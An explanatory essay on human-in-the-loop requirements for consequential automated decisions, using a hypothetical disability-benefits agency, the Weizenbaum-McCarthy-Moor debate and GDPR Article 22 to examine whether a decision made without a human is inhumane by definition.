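# Human-in-the-loop requirements for consequential automated decisions, and whether removing the human makes a decision inhumane

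## What human-in-the-loop requirements are

A human-in-the-loop requirement is a rule that a human must make a decision, or approve a machine's decision before it takes effect. Such rules mostly concern decisions that can seriously harm someone, such as a dismissal, a refused benefit, a prison sentence or a military strike. Governments and companies now leave much of the work behind these decisions to software, and lawmakers often respond by requiring a person somewhere in the process. A related idea is the right to a human decision, which is the affected person's claim to have a human make or review the decision. According to *The right to human decision*, the African Union, Canada, China, the European Union, the United Arab Emirates, the United States and Uruguay have endorsed some version of this right, with little public attention.

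The American law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) observe in *Humans in the Loop* that even policymakers who intend to put a human in the loop rarely state what they want that human to accomplish. Without such a statement, they argue, nobody can tell whether adding the human has worked.

### Automated and consequential decisions

A solely automated decision is one that takes effect without any human having considered the individual case. Humans are always involved at some earlier stage, because they design the software, choose the data it learns from and set the score below which it refuses a claim. But an official who set that score in January has not considered a claim that arrives in June. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, therefore argues that the dispute is better understood as being about when humans are involved than about whether they are.

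Software that sorts or scores cases but leaves the last step to an official is harder to classify, and it can still do a lot of damage. *When Is a Decision Automated?* (Palmiotto, 2024) describes a tool that the British Home Office used between 2015 and 2020 to sort visa applicants into three risk levels, partly by nationality. When two campaigning organisations challenged the tool, the Home Office replied that it only allocated applications and did not decide them. That may be accurate, but officers gave more scrutiny to applicants with a higher risk rating. The paper's other example is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which software did not take the decisions, but its risk assessments contributed to accusations that drove thousands of families into debt.

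Human-in-the-loop requirements apply to decisions that are both automated and consequential. A decision about a particular person is consequential if it seriously affects that person's life, liberty, health, livelihood or legal position. European data-protection law has a similar threshold, which covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. *Personal Data as a Human Right* (2026), which demands a human in the loop in all consequential decisions, gives credit, healthcare, employment, criminal justice and access to essential services as examples. The requirements don't cover automated decisions with minor effects, such as film recommendations, or consequential decisions made without a machine.

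### In, on and out of the loop

Much of the vocabulary comes from the debate about armed robots. In its 2012 report *Losing Humanity*, Human Rights Watch sorted such weapons by the human's role. A robot with a human in the loop can select targets and use force only on a human's command. With a human on the loop, it can do both while an operator oversees it and can override it. With humans out of the loop, it can do both without human input. DiNapoli (2026) still defines the terms in much the same way in *The End of the Loop*.

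Outside the military, writers use these terms more loosely. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, complain that "human in the loop" can mean either a person who labels training examples or a manager who could in theory override a hiring recommendation. They propose defining the terms by what the human's action causes instead of by a position in or on a loop. A human is in the loop if the process produces no effective decision without their contribution, and on the loop if the process runs by default but they can stop or change it. When the human goes to lunch, cases pile up in the first arrangement and go through in the second. An older scale of automation levels treats the difference as a single step, from a computer that acts if the human approves to one that acts unless the human vetoes it within a limited time. Baum and Laux regard it as a difference in kind.

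Crootof and colleagues draw the line elsewhere. They count anyone who can intervene in an individual decision as in the loop, including some people whom others would describe as on the loop. In their example, a company screens job applicants with software. Humans are off the loop if nobody reviews or oversees the rejections, but a human is in the loop once somebody can change an individual rejection. This definition suits their survey of the law, but it covers both people who must approve a decision and people who can only intervene in it. In the narrower usage, a human is in the loop only if no decision takes effect until a human has approved or made it.

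### A benefits agency with 10,000 claims

Suppose that an agency receives 10,000 claims for disability benefit a year and decides them with a machine. A program compares each file with past claims and grants or refuses the benefit. It refuses 4,000 people, of whom 400 in fact qualify under the law. (All these numbers are invented.)

One of the 400 is a former warehouse worker with multiple sclerosis, an illness whose symptoms can come and go. Last spring she went back to work and lasted eleven weeks. In past claims, people who had worked recently were usually fit for work, so the program gives her a low score and refuses her claim. Her file also contains a letter in which her employer explains that she could not finish her shifts.

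If the agency keeps a human in the loop, the refusal is a draft that waits in a queue for a reviewer, the human who checks the machine's output. He may read the employer's letter, telephone the applicant and grant the benefit. This is an override, because he replaces the machine's output with a different decision. He may instead sign the draft, and then the refusal takes effect. Until he decides, the applicant has not been refused, but she receives no money.

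Nevada has planned a process of this type for unemployment benefits. According to AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025), software would draft a ruling from the hearing transcript and documents, and at least one human referee would review each draft. Referees would sign the drafts they agree with and revise the others, and the department would then investigate the discrepancies. The stated hope is to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes. For 10,000 claims, that would reduce the work from 30,000 hours to about 830, which explains the appeal but raises the question of how much a referee can consider in five minutes.

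With a human on the loop, the refusal of the warehouse worker's claim goes out after two days unless a supervisor stops it. The supervisor can open any file, but he concentrates on those with scores close to the cut-off. Hers is well below it, so he never sees the letter from her employer. Her refusal is then a solely automated decision, even though a supervisor was on duty. Some supervisors only read the logs afterwards and adjust the program, which Baum and Laux also classify as human on the loop. That may help next year's claimants, but it doesn't help her.

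With humans out of the loop, the refusal letter reaches her within minutes and nobody monitors the decisions. Michigan's unemployment agency once ran a system close to this, known as MIDAS. It flagged people for fraud and sent questionnaires to mailboxes that many of them did not monitor. If they didn't answer, it began taking money from their wages and tax refunds without any human involvement. Crootof and colleagues report that a later audit found an error rate of 93 percent. Where a human had reviewed the case, 44 percent of the fraud findings were wrong, which is much lower but still very high, though the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways. After a lawsuit, the state committed to involving a human in every fraud determination, in effect moving from out of the loop to in the loop.

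A reviewer can be in the loop and still rubber-stamp decisions, which means approving them without assessing the case. Baum and Laux count a mandatory signature as a gate, however routine the signing becomes. A reviewer who clears the queue without opening the files is therefore in the loop, although no human has considered the warehouse worker's case. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) raises the same worry about British law, under which perfunctory human involvement may be enough to avoid safeguards meant for automated decisions.

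A different failure is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available information shows it to be wrong. A reviewer with this bias may read the file, including the employer's letter, and still sign the refusal because they assume the program was right.

### Three forms of a right to a human decision

In the cases described so far, the agency has chosen the arrangement. A right to a human decision gives the claimant a say in that choice or takes it away from the agency. *The right to human decision* distinguishes a right to contest, a right to opt out and a right to exclude machines. Shany (2023), in *From digital rights to international human rights*, finds the same variety among existing laws and treaties, which also differ in which decisions they cover and how much human involvement they require.

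A right to contest applies after the machine has decided, and lets the affected person take the decision to a human reviewer who has the authority to change it. For example, a job applicant who learns that a program has rejected her CV can ask the employer to have a person read it. In the benefits agency, the warehouse worker would receive her refusal, object, and wait for a reviewer to open her file. If a refused claimant does not object, the refusal stands without human review, even if it is wrong.

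Opting out means asking for a human in advance. A mortgage applicant might tick a box to have a loan officer, rather than the bank's software, assess the application. The warehouse worker would have to make this choice when she filed her claim, before she knew how the program would treat an eleven-week spell of work. She might also have to guess whether a caseworker would treat it any better.

Exclusion keeps machines out of a whole class of decisions. A school might let software mark tests but bar it from any part in expelling a pupil. Under exclusion, the benefits agency's caseworkers would decide all 10,000 claims without the program. A claimant would not have to object, but she also could not choose the program if she trusted it more than the caseworker. In that respect, exclusion is less like a personal entitlement than the other forms are. A milder version lets the machine advise but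 not make the final decision, which amounts to requiring a human in the loop.

### What the human is for

Supporters of human-in-the-loop requirements say that a reviewer may catch factual errors, correct a bias in the data, or notice when a sound general rule goes wrong in an unusual case. Discretion, the authority to depart from a general rule or prediction because of the particulars of a case, would let the reviewer act on these observations and perhaps show mercy to someone the rule treats harshly. The reviewer may also listen to the claimant, give reasons that the claimant can answer, and take responsibility for the result. Participants in the research reported in *People can change, and patterns can be broken* (2026) valued human judgment for "grey areas" and individual circumstances. Others hold that judgment by a fellow human protects dignity, a person's standing as someone who may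 not be treated as a mere object or instrument. Crootof and colleagues list nine roles in all, which also include taking over when the system breaks down, slowing the process, helping people deal with the system, showing that somebody has done something, and keeping a human in a job.

Several items on this list concern procedural fairness, which is the fairness of how a decision is reached rather than of the decision itself. An agency that never lets a claimant see or answer the evidence has used an unfair procedure, even if it was right to refuse the claim.

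There are two kinds of reason to want any of this from a human. An instrumental reason is that a human makes decisions more accurate, better suited to the case, or easier to challenge. An intrinsic reason is that the human's absence is itself a wrong, even when the decision is correct. The warehouse worker's case does not separate the two, because she has a complaint on either ground. A better test is one of the 3,600 claimants whom the program correctly refused. If a reviewer would have reached the same result and added nothing else useful, that claimant has no instrumental complaint, but on the intrinsic view the agency has still wronged him.

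Scholars divide roughly along this line. Huq examines accuracy, participation and reasons, individual treatment and wider social costs, and concludes that none of them justifies a general right to a human decision. In most cases he would prefer a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* restates his view as a right to better decisions, whether humans or machines make them, which is an almost purely instrumental position. Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, considers motives from accuracy to dignity and concludes that the right has failed on all of them. He wants human involvement before, after and above the loop instead. Crootof and colleagues find both kinds of reason in the appeal to dignity. The strong version holds that a human's participation in itself makes a decision more humane. The weaker version, which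 they consider perhaps more palatable, values the human for serving some function, such as supplying context or giving the affected person a way to object.

*Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2026) tested this distinction in people's preferences. It asked 1,919 American job seekers to choose between pairs of hiring systems, which varied in how many qualified applicants they wrongly rejected (10, 20 or 30 percent) and, among other things, in whether a rejected applicant could ask for human review. If applicants want human review only to correct mistakes, they should care more about it when mistakes are more common, but the respondents did not. They were not told how well the review worked, though, and applicants' preferences do not settle what an employer owes them.

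Someone can value a procedure for its own sake without valuing human involvement for its own sake. For example, they may believe that a claimant who is correctly refused must still have a hearing, whatever its effect on the result, and yet accept a hearing before a machine. To value a human decision intrinsically, they must also believe that only consideration by a human counts.

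## Whether a decision without a human is inhuman by definition

Many people, according to Huq, feel vulnerable to "an inhuman and inhumane machine logic" when software settles important matters about them. Someone who talks this way may mean that the software did something terrible to them. They may also mean that nobody needs to look at what it did, because a decision without a human is inhuman whatever its result. The second thought amounts to a definitional argument:

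1. No human made the decision.
2. A decision that no human made is not human.
3. What is not human is inhuman.
4. What is inhuman is wrong.
5. Therefore, the decision is wrong.

Few people would write the argument out like this, but anyone who calls an automated refusal inhuman and gives no further reason is relying on something close to it. If the argument were sound, even the claimants whom the benefits agency's program correctly refused would have a valid complaint. The agency could not defend itself by proving that the program makes fewer mistakes than its caseworkers, because the complaint is not about mistakes.

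Step 2 is harmless. Step 1 is less secure than it looks, and steps 3 and 4 are hard to hold together.

### Whether the machine decides, and whether no human does

One way to reject step 1 is to say that machines can't make decisions at all. Moor (1979), in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, replied by separating two senses of "making a decision". In the narrow sense, it is just selecting a course of action, as when someone picks any card during a card trick. In the broad sense, it also includes the work before the selection, such as identifying the options and weighing them. A sceptic might grant that computers decide in the narrow sense, much as a tossed coin does, but deny that they do in the broad one.

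Moor's counterexample was a program by A. L. Samuel that played checkers. It looked a few moves ahead, scored the resulting positions with a formula, and adjusted the weights in the formula as it played more games. A human could play by the same formula, only more slowly, and nobody would then deny that the human was deciding. Nor did Moor think that deciding has to be conscious, since drivers make complicated decisions in heavy traffic while thinking about something else. (The driver is at least a conscious being who could start paying attention, so this example is weaker than the first.)

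Moor also considered the objection that people make the decisions and merely use computers to do so. He thought this confuses the power to decide with the ability to decide. Many people have the ability to make an American president's decisions, but only one person at a time has the power. Voters use the president to make these decisions, but the president still makes them. In the benefits agency, the program has the same ability under every arrangement, but it has the power only where its refusals take effect without anyone's approval.

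People who still deny that machines decide have a problem with step 1. If the program did not decide the warehouse worker's claim, then perhaps the agency decided it using the program, in which case humans made the decision and step 1 is false. Otherwise nobody decided it, which would be a serious complaint, but a different one from the argument's claim that the decision was inhuman.

The other half of step 1 is the claim that no human made the decision. Huq doubts that this is ever strictly true. He points to the engineers who design the program, the people who produced its training data, and those who correct the results and maintain the machines once the system is running. Arrest records used as training data, for example, can reflect the assumptions of the officers who made the arrests. Huq wrote in 2020 and allowed that some of the engineering might become automatic. But even if software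 did all the design work, some person or institution would still have chosen to let it decide claims.

This is why Huq treats the dispute as one about timing. A claimant who demands a human decision wants somebody to exercise judgment after the program has processed her case, and knowing that an engineer once calibrated the program does little to satisfy her. He compares the demand to the legal distinction between rules and standards. A speed limit is a rule because the legislature fixes its content before anyone drives, whereas a duty to drive reasonably is a standard because a court decides what it requires afterwards, when it looks at what a particular driver did.

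Step 1 can therefore hold if it means only that the decision was solely automated. But this makes the rest of the argument harder, because when the human contributed seems to have little to do with inhumanity. When a legislature sets the pension age at 67, it settles the claim of a 66-year-old whom no legislator has met. The clerk who rejects his form considers only his date of birth and adds no more judgment than a program would, yet hardly anyone would call the rejection inhuman. Huq accordingly says that the demand needs a moral ground of its own if it is to be more than "something like an aesthetic preference".

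### Nonhuman, inhuman and inhumane

The word "inhuman" has several meanings. An inhuman shriek seems not to come from a human, so "inhuman" there means nonhuman. Prison conditions are inhuman when the guards fail to treat the prisoners as human beings. "Inhuman" can also mean inhumane, that is, cruel or without compassion. The definitional argument depends on which meaning the word has in steps 3 and 4.

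If "inhuman" means nonhuman, step 3 is trivially true, but step 4 becomes the claim that whatever is not human is wrong. That is false, because the weather is not human and is not wrong. If step 4 is limited to decisions, it only repeats the conclusion, so anyone who doubts the conclusion will doubt step 4 for the same reason.

If "inhuman" means failing to treat someone as a human being, step 4 becomes very plausible, but step 3 becomes the claim that every decision without a human fails to treat the affected person as a human being. This may be true, but it is a substantive claim. Someone who believes it has to explain what the failure is and why it happens every time, even when the program grants what the claimant asked for. Reading "inhuman" as "inhumane" makes step 3 harder to defend, because every such decision would then have to be cruel or without compassion.

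The argument seems to work only if the word changes its meaning between the two steps, which philosophers call equivocation. This does not make machine decisions acceptable. A defender of human decisions can choose the second meaning and try to prove step 3, which the definition alone does not establish. Most of the serious arguments on the subject, including those about dignity, try to do this.

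### A lottery, a judge and a tired official

If a hospital has one liver for two patients who are equally ill, have waited equally long and would benefit equally, it could draw lots, so that no human chooses who receives it. The patient who loses suffers a terrible misfortune, but it is hard to see who has treated him inhumanely. He would have more reason to complain if a human had chosen between them on a hunch.

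A defender of step 3 might reply that the hospital's staff did make a decision, because they checked the two patients' claims and chose to draw lots. But managers at the benefits agency also made a decision when they adopted the program, and a choice made in advance cannot count as a human decision in one case and not in the other. A more promising reply is that a lottery does not assess anybody. The draw does not rank one patient below the other, whereas a program that gives the warehouse worker a low score ranks her below other claimants. This difference may well matter morally, but it changes the objection from one about the absence of a human to one about being assessed by a machine.

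If a judge sentences a hungry man to twenty years for stealing bread and jokes about it from the bench, the decision is inhumane even though a human made it. This shows that "inhuman", when people use it to condemn, cannot simply mean "nonhuman", because then calling the judge's sentence inhuman would be a contradiction. The case is consistent with step 3, which allows that humans can be inhuman too.

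The third case changes the facts of the warehouse worker's claim. An official at the end of a long shift would have opened her file, noticed the eleven weeks of work and refused the benefit. A better program than the agency's weighs her employer's letter properly and grants the benefit, and no human looks at the file. According to the definitional argument, this grant is as wrong as an automated refusal. A determined defender could accept this and say that she still missed something, because nobody at the agency thought about her. Yet she would hardly want her claim moved from the program to the official. The defender could also restrict the argument to unfavourable decisions, since people rarely complain about automated grants. But then a decision is wrong partly because it harms the claimant, and the absence of a human is no longer enough to make it wrong.

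### What "inhumane" describes

Philosophers call "inhumane" a thick concept, a term that Bernard Williams made familiar in the 1980s. A thick concept both describes and evaluates. Someone who calls an act cruel condemns it and also describes roughly what happened, which is that one person made another suffer and either wanted this or did not care. "Wrong" is thin by comparison, because it condemns an act but barely describes it. Disapproval alone is not enough to justify using a thick term, because the description must also fit.

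"Inhumane" mostly describes the treatment someone receives. People call a mousetrap humane if it catches the mouse without hurting it, even though the trap feels no compassion. "Inhumane" can also mean "without compassion", but people don't apply it to everything that lacks compassion, such as a flood. They use it for an agent who ought to have shown compassion, or for treatment that a compassionate person would refuse to inflict. A program that stops a dying man's benefit because he missed an appointment inflicts such treatment, and the officials who installed it may have lacked the compassion they ought to have shown. Neither is true of a program that rightly grants the warehouse worker's claim.

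In *Principia Ethica* (1903), the philosopher G. E. Moore gave a test for definitions of this sort, known as the open-question argument. He argued that "good" cannot mean something like "pleasant", because people who understand both words can still disagree about whether a pleasant thing is good. If the words meant the same thing, the question would be as pointless as asking whether a bachelor is unmarried. Similarly, people who know what "inhumane" means can ask whether a decision made without a human was inhumane, and in the case of the liver they can answer no. By contrast, anyone who asks whether it was inhumane to starve prisoners for fun has probably not understood the word. The test therefore rules out the absence of a human as the meaning of "inhumane", though it does not rule out every description that someone might offer.

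Moore's argument has a well-known weakness. People who understood the word "water" could once ask whether water was H2O, and it was, so an open question doesn't rule out that two descriptions with different meanings apply to the same thing. Someone might likewise say that a decision made without a human is always inhuman, even though the words differ in meaning. The comparison is fair, but it gives up the definitional argument. Chemists discovered the composition of water by experiment, and a similar moral discovery would also need support beyond the definitions of words. Someone might instead insist that the question is closed because that is how they use the word. Anyone may use it that way, but other people then have no reason to accept step 4 for the redefined word.

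### Whether such a decision is unfair by definition

People make similar claims about fairness. Huq quotes research by Reuben Binns and colleagues in which some people felt that the very idea of an algorithm deciding something important from past data was unfair. How common that feeling is and what causes it are empirical questions. Whether procedural fairness requires a human decision-maker by definition is a separate question.

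Lawyers commonly expect that in a fair procedure, a person learns the case against them, can answer it, has it decided by someone with no stake in the result, receives reasons and can appeal. A caseworker who refuses a claim on secret evidence breaks several of these requirements, even though the caseworker is human. Some procedures are fair because no one's judgment enters into them. When two football captains toss a coin for the kick-off, having the referee choose a side instead would not make the procedure fairer.

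The usual list of requirements does not show that humans are optional, because the lawyers who developed it had never met a non-human decision-maker and had no reason to specify a human. Some of the requirements may also turn out to need one. A claimant who answers the evidence presumably wants somebody to understand her answer, and it is disputed whether a machine can do that in the relevant sense. But that dispute is about whether a machine could meet the requirement, and there would be nothing to dispute if fairness included a human by definition.

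Some procedures include humans by definition, and the jury is the clearest example. American defendants have a constitutional right to a jury trial. Huq reasons that if this right prevents a judge from taking the jury's place, it must all the more prevent a machine from doing so. A jury consists of people, so a defendant who received a verdict from software would have a complaint even if the verdict were correct. But the defendant would have this complaint only because the law promised a jury. Many countries try defendants without juries, and those trials are not unfair for that reason alone. A legislature that enacts a right to a human decision also creates a procedure that includes a human by definition, and an agency that leaves the human out breaks the law. This doesn't settle whether the legislature had a good reason to create the right.

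### Weizenbaum, McCarthy and Moor

The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum argued that some decisions are unfit for machines, however well the machines perform. He had written ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, but turned against his field's ambitions in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). Buchanan's *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) described it as a book about the immorality of giving computers "tasks that ought to be done only by humans".

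Judging and psychiatry were two of those tasks. In a passage that Moor quotes, Weizenbaum admits that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgments, but compares this to flipping coins in a very sophisticated way. He says they may reach correct decisions in some cases, but always "on bases no human being should be willing to accept". He calls it a "monstrous obscenity" even to ask what a judge knows that we cannot tell a computer. *Judging Computation* connects this unease with the worry that people would use computers without properly understanding the decision problem. Weizenbaum insisted that the issues were ethical, not technological or mathematical. Better accuracy could not have satisfied him, since he already granted that the machine might be right.

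John McCarthy, who led artificial intelligence research at Stanford, circulated a hostile review of Weizenbaum's book. He associated it with the politics of the new left and saw no objection to a machine that practised psychotherapy if it cured people. In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) replied angrily that McCarthy had misread him. He had written in the book that he saw no limit to the intelligence a computer might attain, but that this intelligence must remain alien to human intelligence in a certain range of human affairs, because a computer learns about the world through a different kind of experience.

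In the *Response*, Weizenbaum also defined dehumanizing a person as treating them as less than a whole person. He applied this first to human surgeons, many of whom, he wrote, come to see their patients as objects to cut and sew, and eventually see everybody that way, including themselves. He thought a surgeon must keep some psychological distance while cutting, but should still, at some level, perceive the patient as a whole person. He thought it even more important that nobody lead patients to regard themselves as mere objects, and he feared that therapy by computer "necessarily" does this.

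Weizenbaum's argument is better than the definitional one. By his own definition, a human can dehumanize someone, so dehumanization is different from the absence of a human. He connected the two by predicting how machine therapy would affect patients' view of themselves, but he used the word "necessarily" instead of giving evidence. Such a prediction could be true for one treatment or decade and false for another.

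McCarthy (1976), in *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate*, rejected the claim that a difference in experience must prevent understanding. His counterexample was people who cannot see, hear or speak but still develop views of the world surprisingly similar to other people's. This shows that someone can lack much ordinary experience and still understand human affairs. But it only partly supports his argument, because a deaf-blind child has a human body, gets hungry and grows up among people who look after her. McCarthy also asked for a definition of obscenity that would let a graduate student in artificial intelligence be sure of avoiding it.

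Their exchange about the word "cure" comes closest to the real disagreement. Weizenbaum had pointed out that prefrontal lobotomy also "cures" certain mental disorders, while terribly harming the patient. McCarthy preferred to say that lobotomy does not cure people, because it destroys essential parts of their personalities. In this sense of the word, everything that matters to the patient counts in judging whether a treatment works. A program that left patients thinking of themselves as objects would fail that test, and researchers could look for the damage using medicine's customary precautions against side effects. McCarthy did not claim that any existing program would pass, and he thought that work on a computer psychotherapist was premature. Weizenbaum could not see how such a system could cure anyone in a sufficiently broad sense of the word. Both men therefore wanted a broad sense of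 "cure", but they disagreed about whether it was already known if a program could achieve it.

Moor agreed with McCarthy on this point. He noted that the "bases" of a computer's decision could mean its internal operation or the justifications it can give. He gave little weight to internal differences, because nearly any two decision-makers can be described as alike or unlike. Samuel's checkers program resembles a human player in looking a few moves ahead but differs from one in using a formula to evaluate the board. Moor expected that if a computer ever exceeded human competence at some kind of decision, its basis would very likely be different. Huq adds that human minds are not transparent either. People deal with each other without knowing how anyone's brain produces a decision, and courts need elaborate rules to evaluate what witnesses say. With a program, one can at least change a single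 fact in the file and run the case again.

Moor thought that the importance of justifications depends on the type of decision. A bettor who keeps picking winning horses doesn't need to explain himself, because the results are clear. Nobody can count a professor's correct and incorrect grades in the same way, so one has to examine the reasons for individual grades. Judicial and psychiatric decisions are more like grading. Moor's evidence that a computer could give reasons was MYCIN, a program that recommended drugs for bacterial infections and could explain which of its more than 200 rules had led to a recommendation. One example of a machine whose reasons a human could check was enough for his argument. In a preliminary evaluation, experts found 75 percent of MYCIN's recommendations acceptable, and Moor noted that experts disagree about the correct therapy in some cases. He argued that it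 was conceivable that a computer would one day give outstanding legal justifications, so Weizenbaum could not know in advance that a computer's bases for its decisions must always be unacceptable.

Moor's test works only if someone can check that the stated justification is the real basis for the decision. MYCIN's explanations listed the rules it had applied, but a program that writes fluent prose might produce an excellent justification for a refusal it reached in some other way. Officials do this too, but in both cases the claimant can infer little about the real reasons from the quality of the stated ones.

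Weizenbaum also described computers as outsiders to human affairs, and argued that they must therefore decide on bases inappropriate to the context. Moor answered that this confuses a lack of information with a lack of competence. A foreign physician may treat the members of a community better than anyone who belongs to it, and a computer that never gets an infection may still be very good at making decisions about infections.

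Moor shared the fear that computers would dehumanize life, but he thought the danger came from people who stop asking whether the machine is competent and why it is better to use it than a human. In his view, life could be dehumanized by computers making decisions that humans should make, or by humans making decisions that computers should make. His article ends by suggesting that some of the most humanistic decisions may come from decision-makers that are not human. He gave no example, and the prediction may be wrong, but readers can understand it and argue about it, which they could not do if "nonhuman" and "inhuman" meant the same thing.

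### Acts that need a person

A judge needs standing as well as competence. A visitor might understand a village's quarrels better than anyone who lives there and still have no standing to condemn a villager. This suggests a much stronger version of the definitional argument, in which certain acts exist only when a person performs them.

Apologies are the easiest example. A vending machine that displays "Sorry" when it has run out of coffee has not apologised, because apologising means admitting a wrong as one's own. Forgiveness is even more restricted, since normally only the victim can forgive, and another human is no better placed to do it than a machine. Condemning an offender means blaming him and holding him to a shared standard, not just reporting that he broke a rule. The philosopher J. L. Austin studied words that perform an act when the right person says them in the right circumstances,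 such as the words that name a ship. If a passer-by says them, he has said nothing false, but the act misfires and the ship remains unnamed.

On this view, a program that prints "guilty" misfires in the same way. The output is not a verdict, so a man imprisoned because of it has been imprisoned without one. His complaint would not depend on error rates and would be just as strong if he had committed the crime. The argument also avoids equating "nonhuman" with "inhuman", because it starts from what condemning is.

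In *Moral Responsibility and Decision-making Computers*, a short competition essay, Alrawashdeh (2023) defends a related view. She follows the philosopher P. F. Strawson, who held that holding someone responsible means having attitudes such as resentment or gratitude towards them. These attitudes make sense only towards moral agents, so one can resent a man who throws a punch but not a cat that bites. She argues that a computer cannot grasp the full weight of moral reasons unless it is conscious and can feel pain. Without these capacities it can harm someone but cannot wrong them, just as a heart attack can kill someone without violating their right to life. As people leave more decisions to computers, victims will less often be able to look a wrongdoer in the eye and say "you have wronged me".

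The comparison with the heart attack isn't quite right, because an agency chooses to use a program. The warehouse worker can say that the agency wronged her by choosing a carelessly built one, even if the program cannot wrong anyone. Alrawashdeh's conclusion would also let machines make some decisions. She distinguishes original decisions, such as a sports body's choice of the rules of a game, from derivative ones, such as a referee's calls under those rules. In her view, only original decisions need a moral agent, and judges, like referees, make derivative ones. Under her argument, a computer could therefore pass judgment, provided that the decision traces back to a person who accepts responsibility for it. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a verdict needs a person to do the condemning. She says the line between the two kinds of decision is often blurry, and a judge's choice between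 probation and five years in prison is a good example.

The view that condemnation needs a person has two consequences. First, a human in the loop may not be enough. A clerk who reads an apology off a screen has not apologised, and a judge who signs a program's verdict unread has perhaps not condemned anyone either. If the argument works, it counts against rubber-stamping as much as against solely automated verdicts. Second, some persons might not be human. Moor excluded computers that are persons from his discussion, and Alrawashdeh's objection would not apply to a machine that was conscious and understood what it is to be human.

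The main counterargument is that official acts are not personal ones. A speed camera can lead to a valid fine although nobody has blamed the driver. A parliament could presumably give a program's output the legal force of a verdict, just as it gives legal force to forms and deadlines, but it could not make it true that somebody blames the defendant when nobody does. So the argument depends on whether blame is an essential part of a verdict, or whether a verdict is a legal status that the state may confer by any reliable method. Speed cameras may be tolerable because the fines are small and carry little blame, and it is much harder to think of a murder conviction in that way.

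Even if the argument succeeds, it covers only consequential decisions that condemn someone, most clearly criminal convictions. Sentencing is a mixed case, because it expresses how serious the crime was but often also involves predicting whether the offender will commit another, which a machine can do without condemning anyone. Dismissing an employee for theft condemns them, unlike making them redundant. In an example of Moor's, a company announces that a computer has decided to lay off 20 percent of the workforce. The company itself decided to cut the jobs, and the computer only worked out which employees had the least seniority, a task of allocation that a machine can do.

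Bail and credit decisions rest largely on predictions. Decisions about donor livers and disability benefits are allocations, and for benefits the agency has to find out who meets the legal conditions. All these decisions can ruin someone's life, but they don't require anybody to blame, forgive or apologise. In 2020 Huq thought that machine decisions were plausible mainly where an agency has many similar cases and plenty of past data, such as welfare, hiring, bail and the predictive part of sentencing. He excluded most trials. At that time, machines could do roughly the tasks that this argument would allow them. Software that drafts whole rulings, like the system planned in Nevada, has made that boundary less clear.

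The same agency may also make decisions of both types. Michigan's unemployment system withheld money from people it flagged for fraud, and the finding of fraud was also an accusation of dishonesty. A refusal of disability benefit is not formally an accusation, but the warehouse worker may well take hers to mean that she has been pretending to be ill. If the agency does mean to accuse her of that, then on this argument a person has to tell her.

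## What the law requires the human to do

A law that requires a human decision also has to define what the human must do. The benefits agency could meet a signature requirement by paying somebody to sign its 4,000 refusals, but if somebody must assess each claim, it needs reviewers with time to read the files and authority to disagree with the program. European lawmakers have worked on this problem since the 1970s, and European courts have produced some of the most detailed tests.

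### From the French law of 1978 to Article 22

Under a data-protection law France adopted in January 1978, a court assessing someone's behaviour could not base its decision on an automated profile of that person. Officials and companies could use such a profile, but not as the only basis for their decision. The law also let people find out and dispute the reasoning behind automated processing when somebody used the results against them.

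The European Union's Data Protection Directive of 1995 adopted the weaker of these two rules, with exceptions. Article 15 gave people a right not to be subject to a decision that significantly affected them and was based solely on automated processing meant to evaluate, for example, their work, creditworthiness or conduct. The European Commission had in effect described automation bias when it explained its draft in 1992. It worried that software produces results that look objective and incontrovertible, so a human may give them too much weight and abdicate his responsibility. But an official who defers to a program is still involved in the decision, so an organisation could argue that the decision was not solely automated and that Article 15 did not apply.

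The legal scholar Meg Leta Jones also saw a concern about personhood behind these rules. In *The right to a human in the loop* (2017), she argued that European lawmakers saw the processing of people by machines alone as a threat to their dignity, whereas American policy tended to welcome automation as fairer and more objective than human officials. On her account, the European rule protects dignity for its own sake, so proof that the machine is accurate would not satisfy it. But the exceptions fit this purpose badly. If a decision without a human treats someone as a mere object, it is not obvious why a company's need to perform a contract should excuse it.

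The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which replaced the Directive in 2018, keeps the rule in Article 22. People have the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. An organisation may still automate such a decision if doing so is necessary for a contract with the person, the person explicitly consents, or EU or national law authorises it. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automation must include its own suitable safeguards.

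Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, including health data. A disability-benefits agency would therefore normally need a law that permits its program, and the warehouse worker's chances of reaching a human would depend on that law's terms.

Because Article 22 is worded as a right, some scholars thought that people had to invoke it. The EU's Court of Justice settled this in 2023, when it treated the article as a prohibition in principle (Mike, 2026, *Another View on Article 22 GDPR*). An organisation must therefore qualify for one of the exceptions before it automates a decision, whether or not anyone objects. If people had to invoke the right, the warehouse worker would first have had to discover that a program had refused her claim. Mike points out that this burden would fall hardest on the people least able to handle it.

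By default, Article 22 in effect requires some human involvement in the decision. Under the exceptions for contracts and consent, it gives people only a right to contest the decision.

### When a decision is "solely" automated

The 2023 case concerned SCHUFA, a German company that scores people on how likely they are to repay their debts. A lender turned down a loan applicant after receiving unfavourable information from SCHUFA. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, and the company explained its method only in general terms, citing trade secrecy. It also said that it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions.

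The Court rejected this division of labour and held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. According to the German court that had referred the case, a poor score almost always led to a refusal. The judges were also concerned that treating only the lender as having made a decision would leave a gap in protection, because SCHUFA would not have had to explain its score as part of a decision and the lender could not have explained a calculation it had never seen.

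This changes what "solely" means in practice. An employee of the lender may have read the application and entered the result, but the Court looked at the earlier step, which no human had taken. If the benefits agency buys its scores from a private firm and its caseworkers refuse nearly everyone below the cut-off, the score could count as the decision, even though each refusal has a caseworker's name on it.

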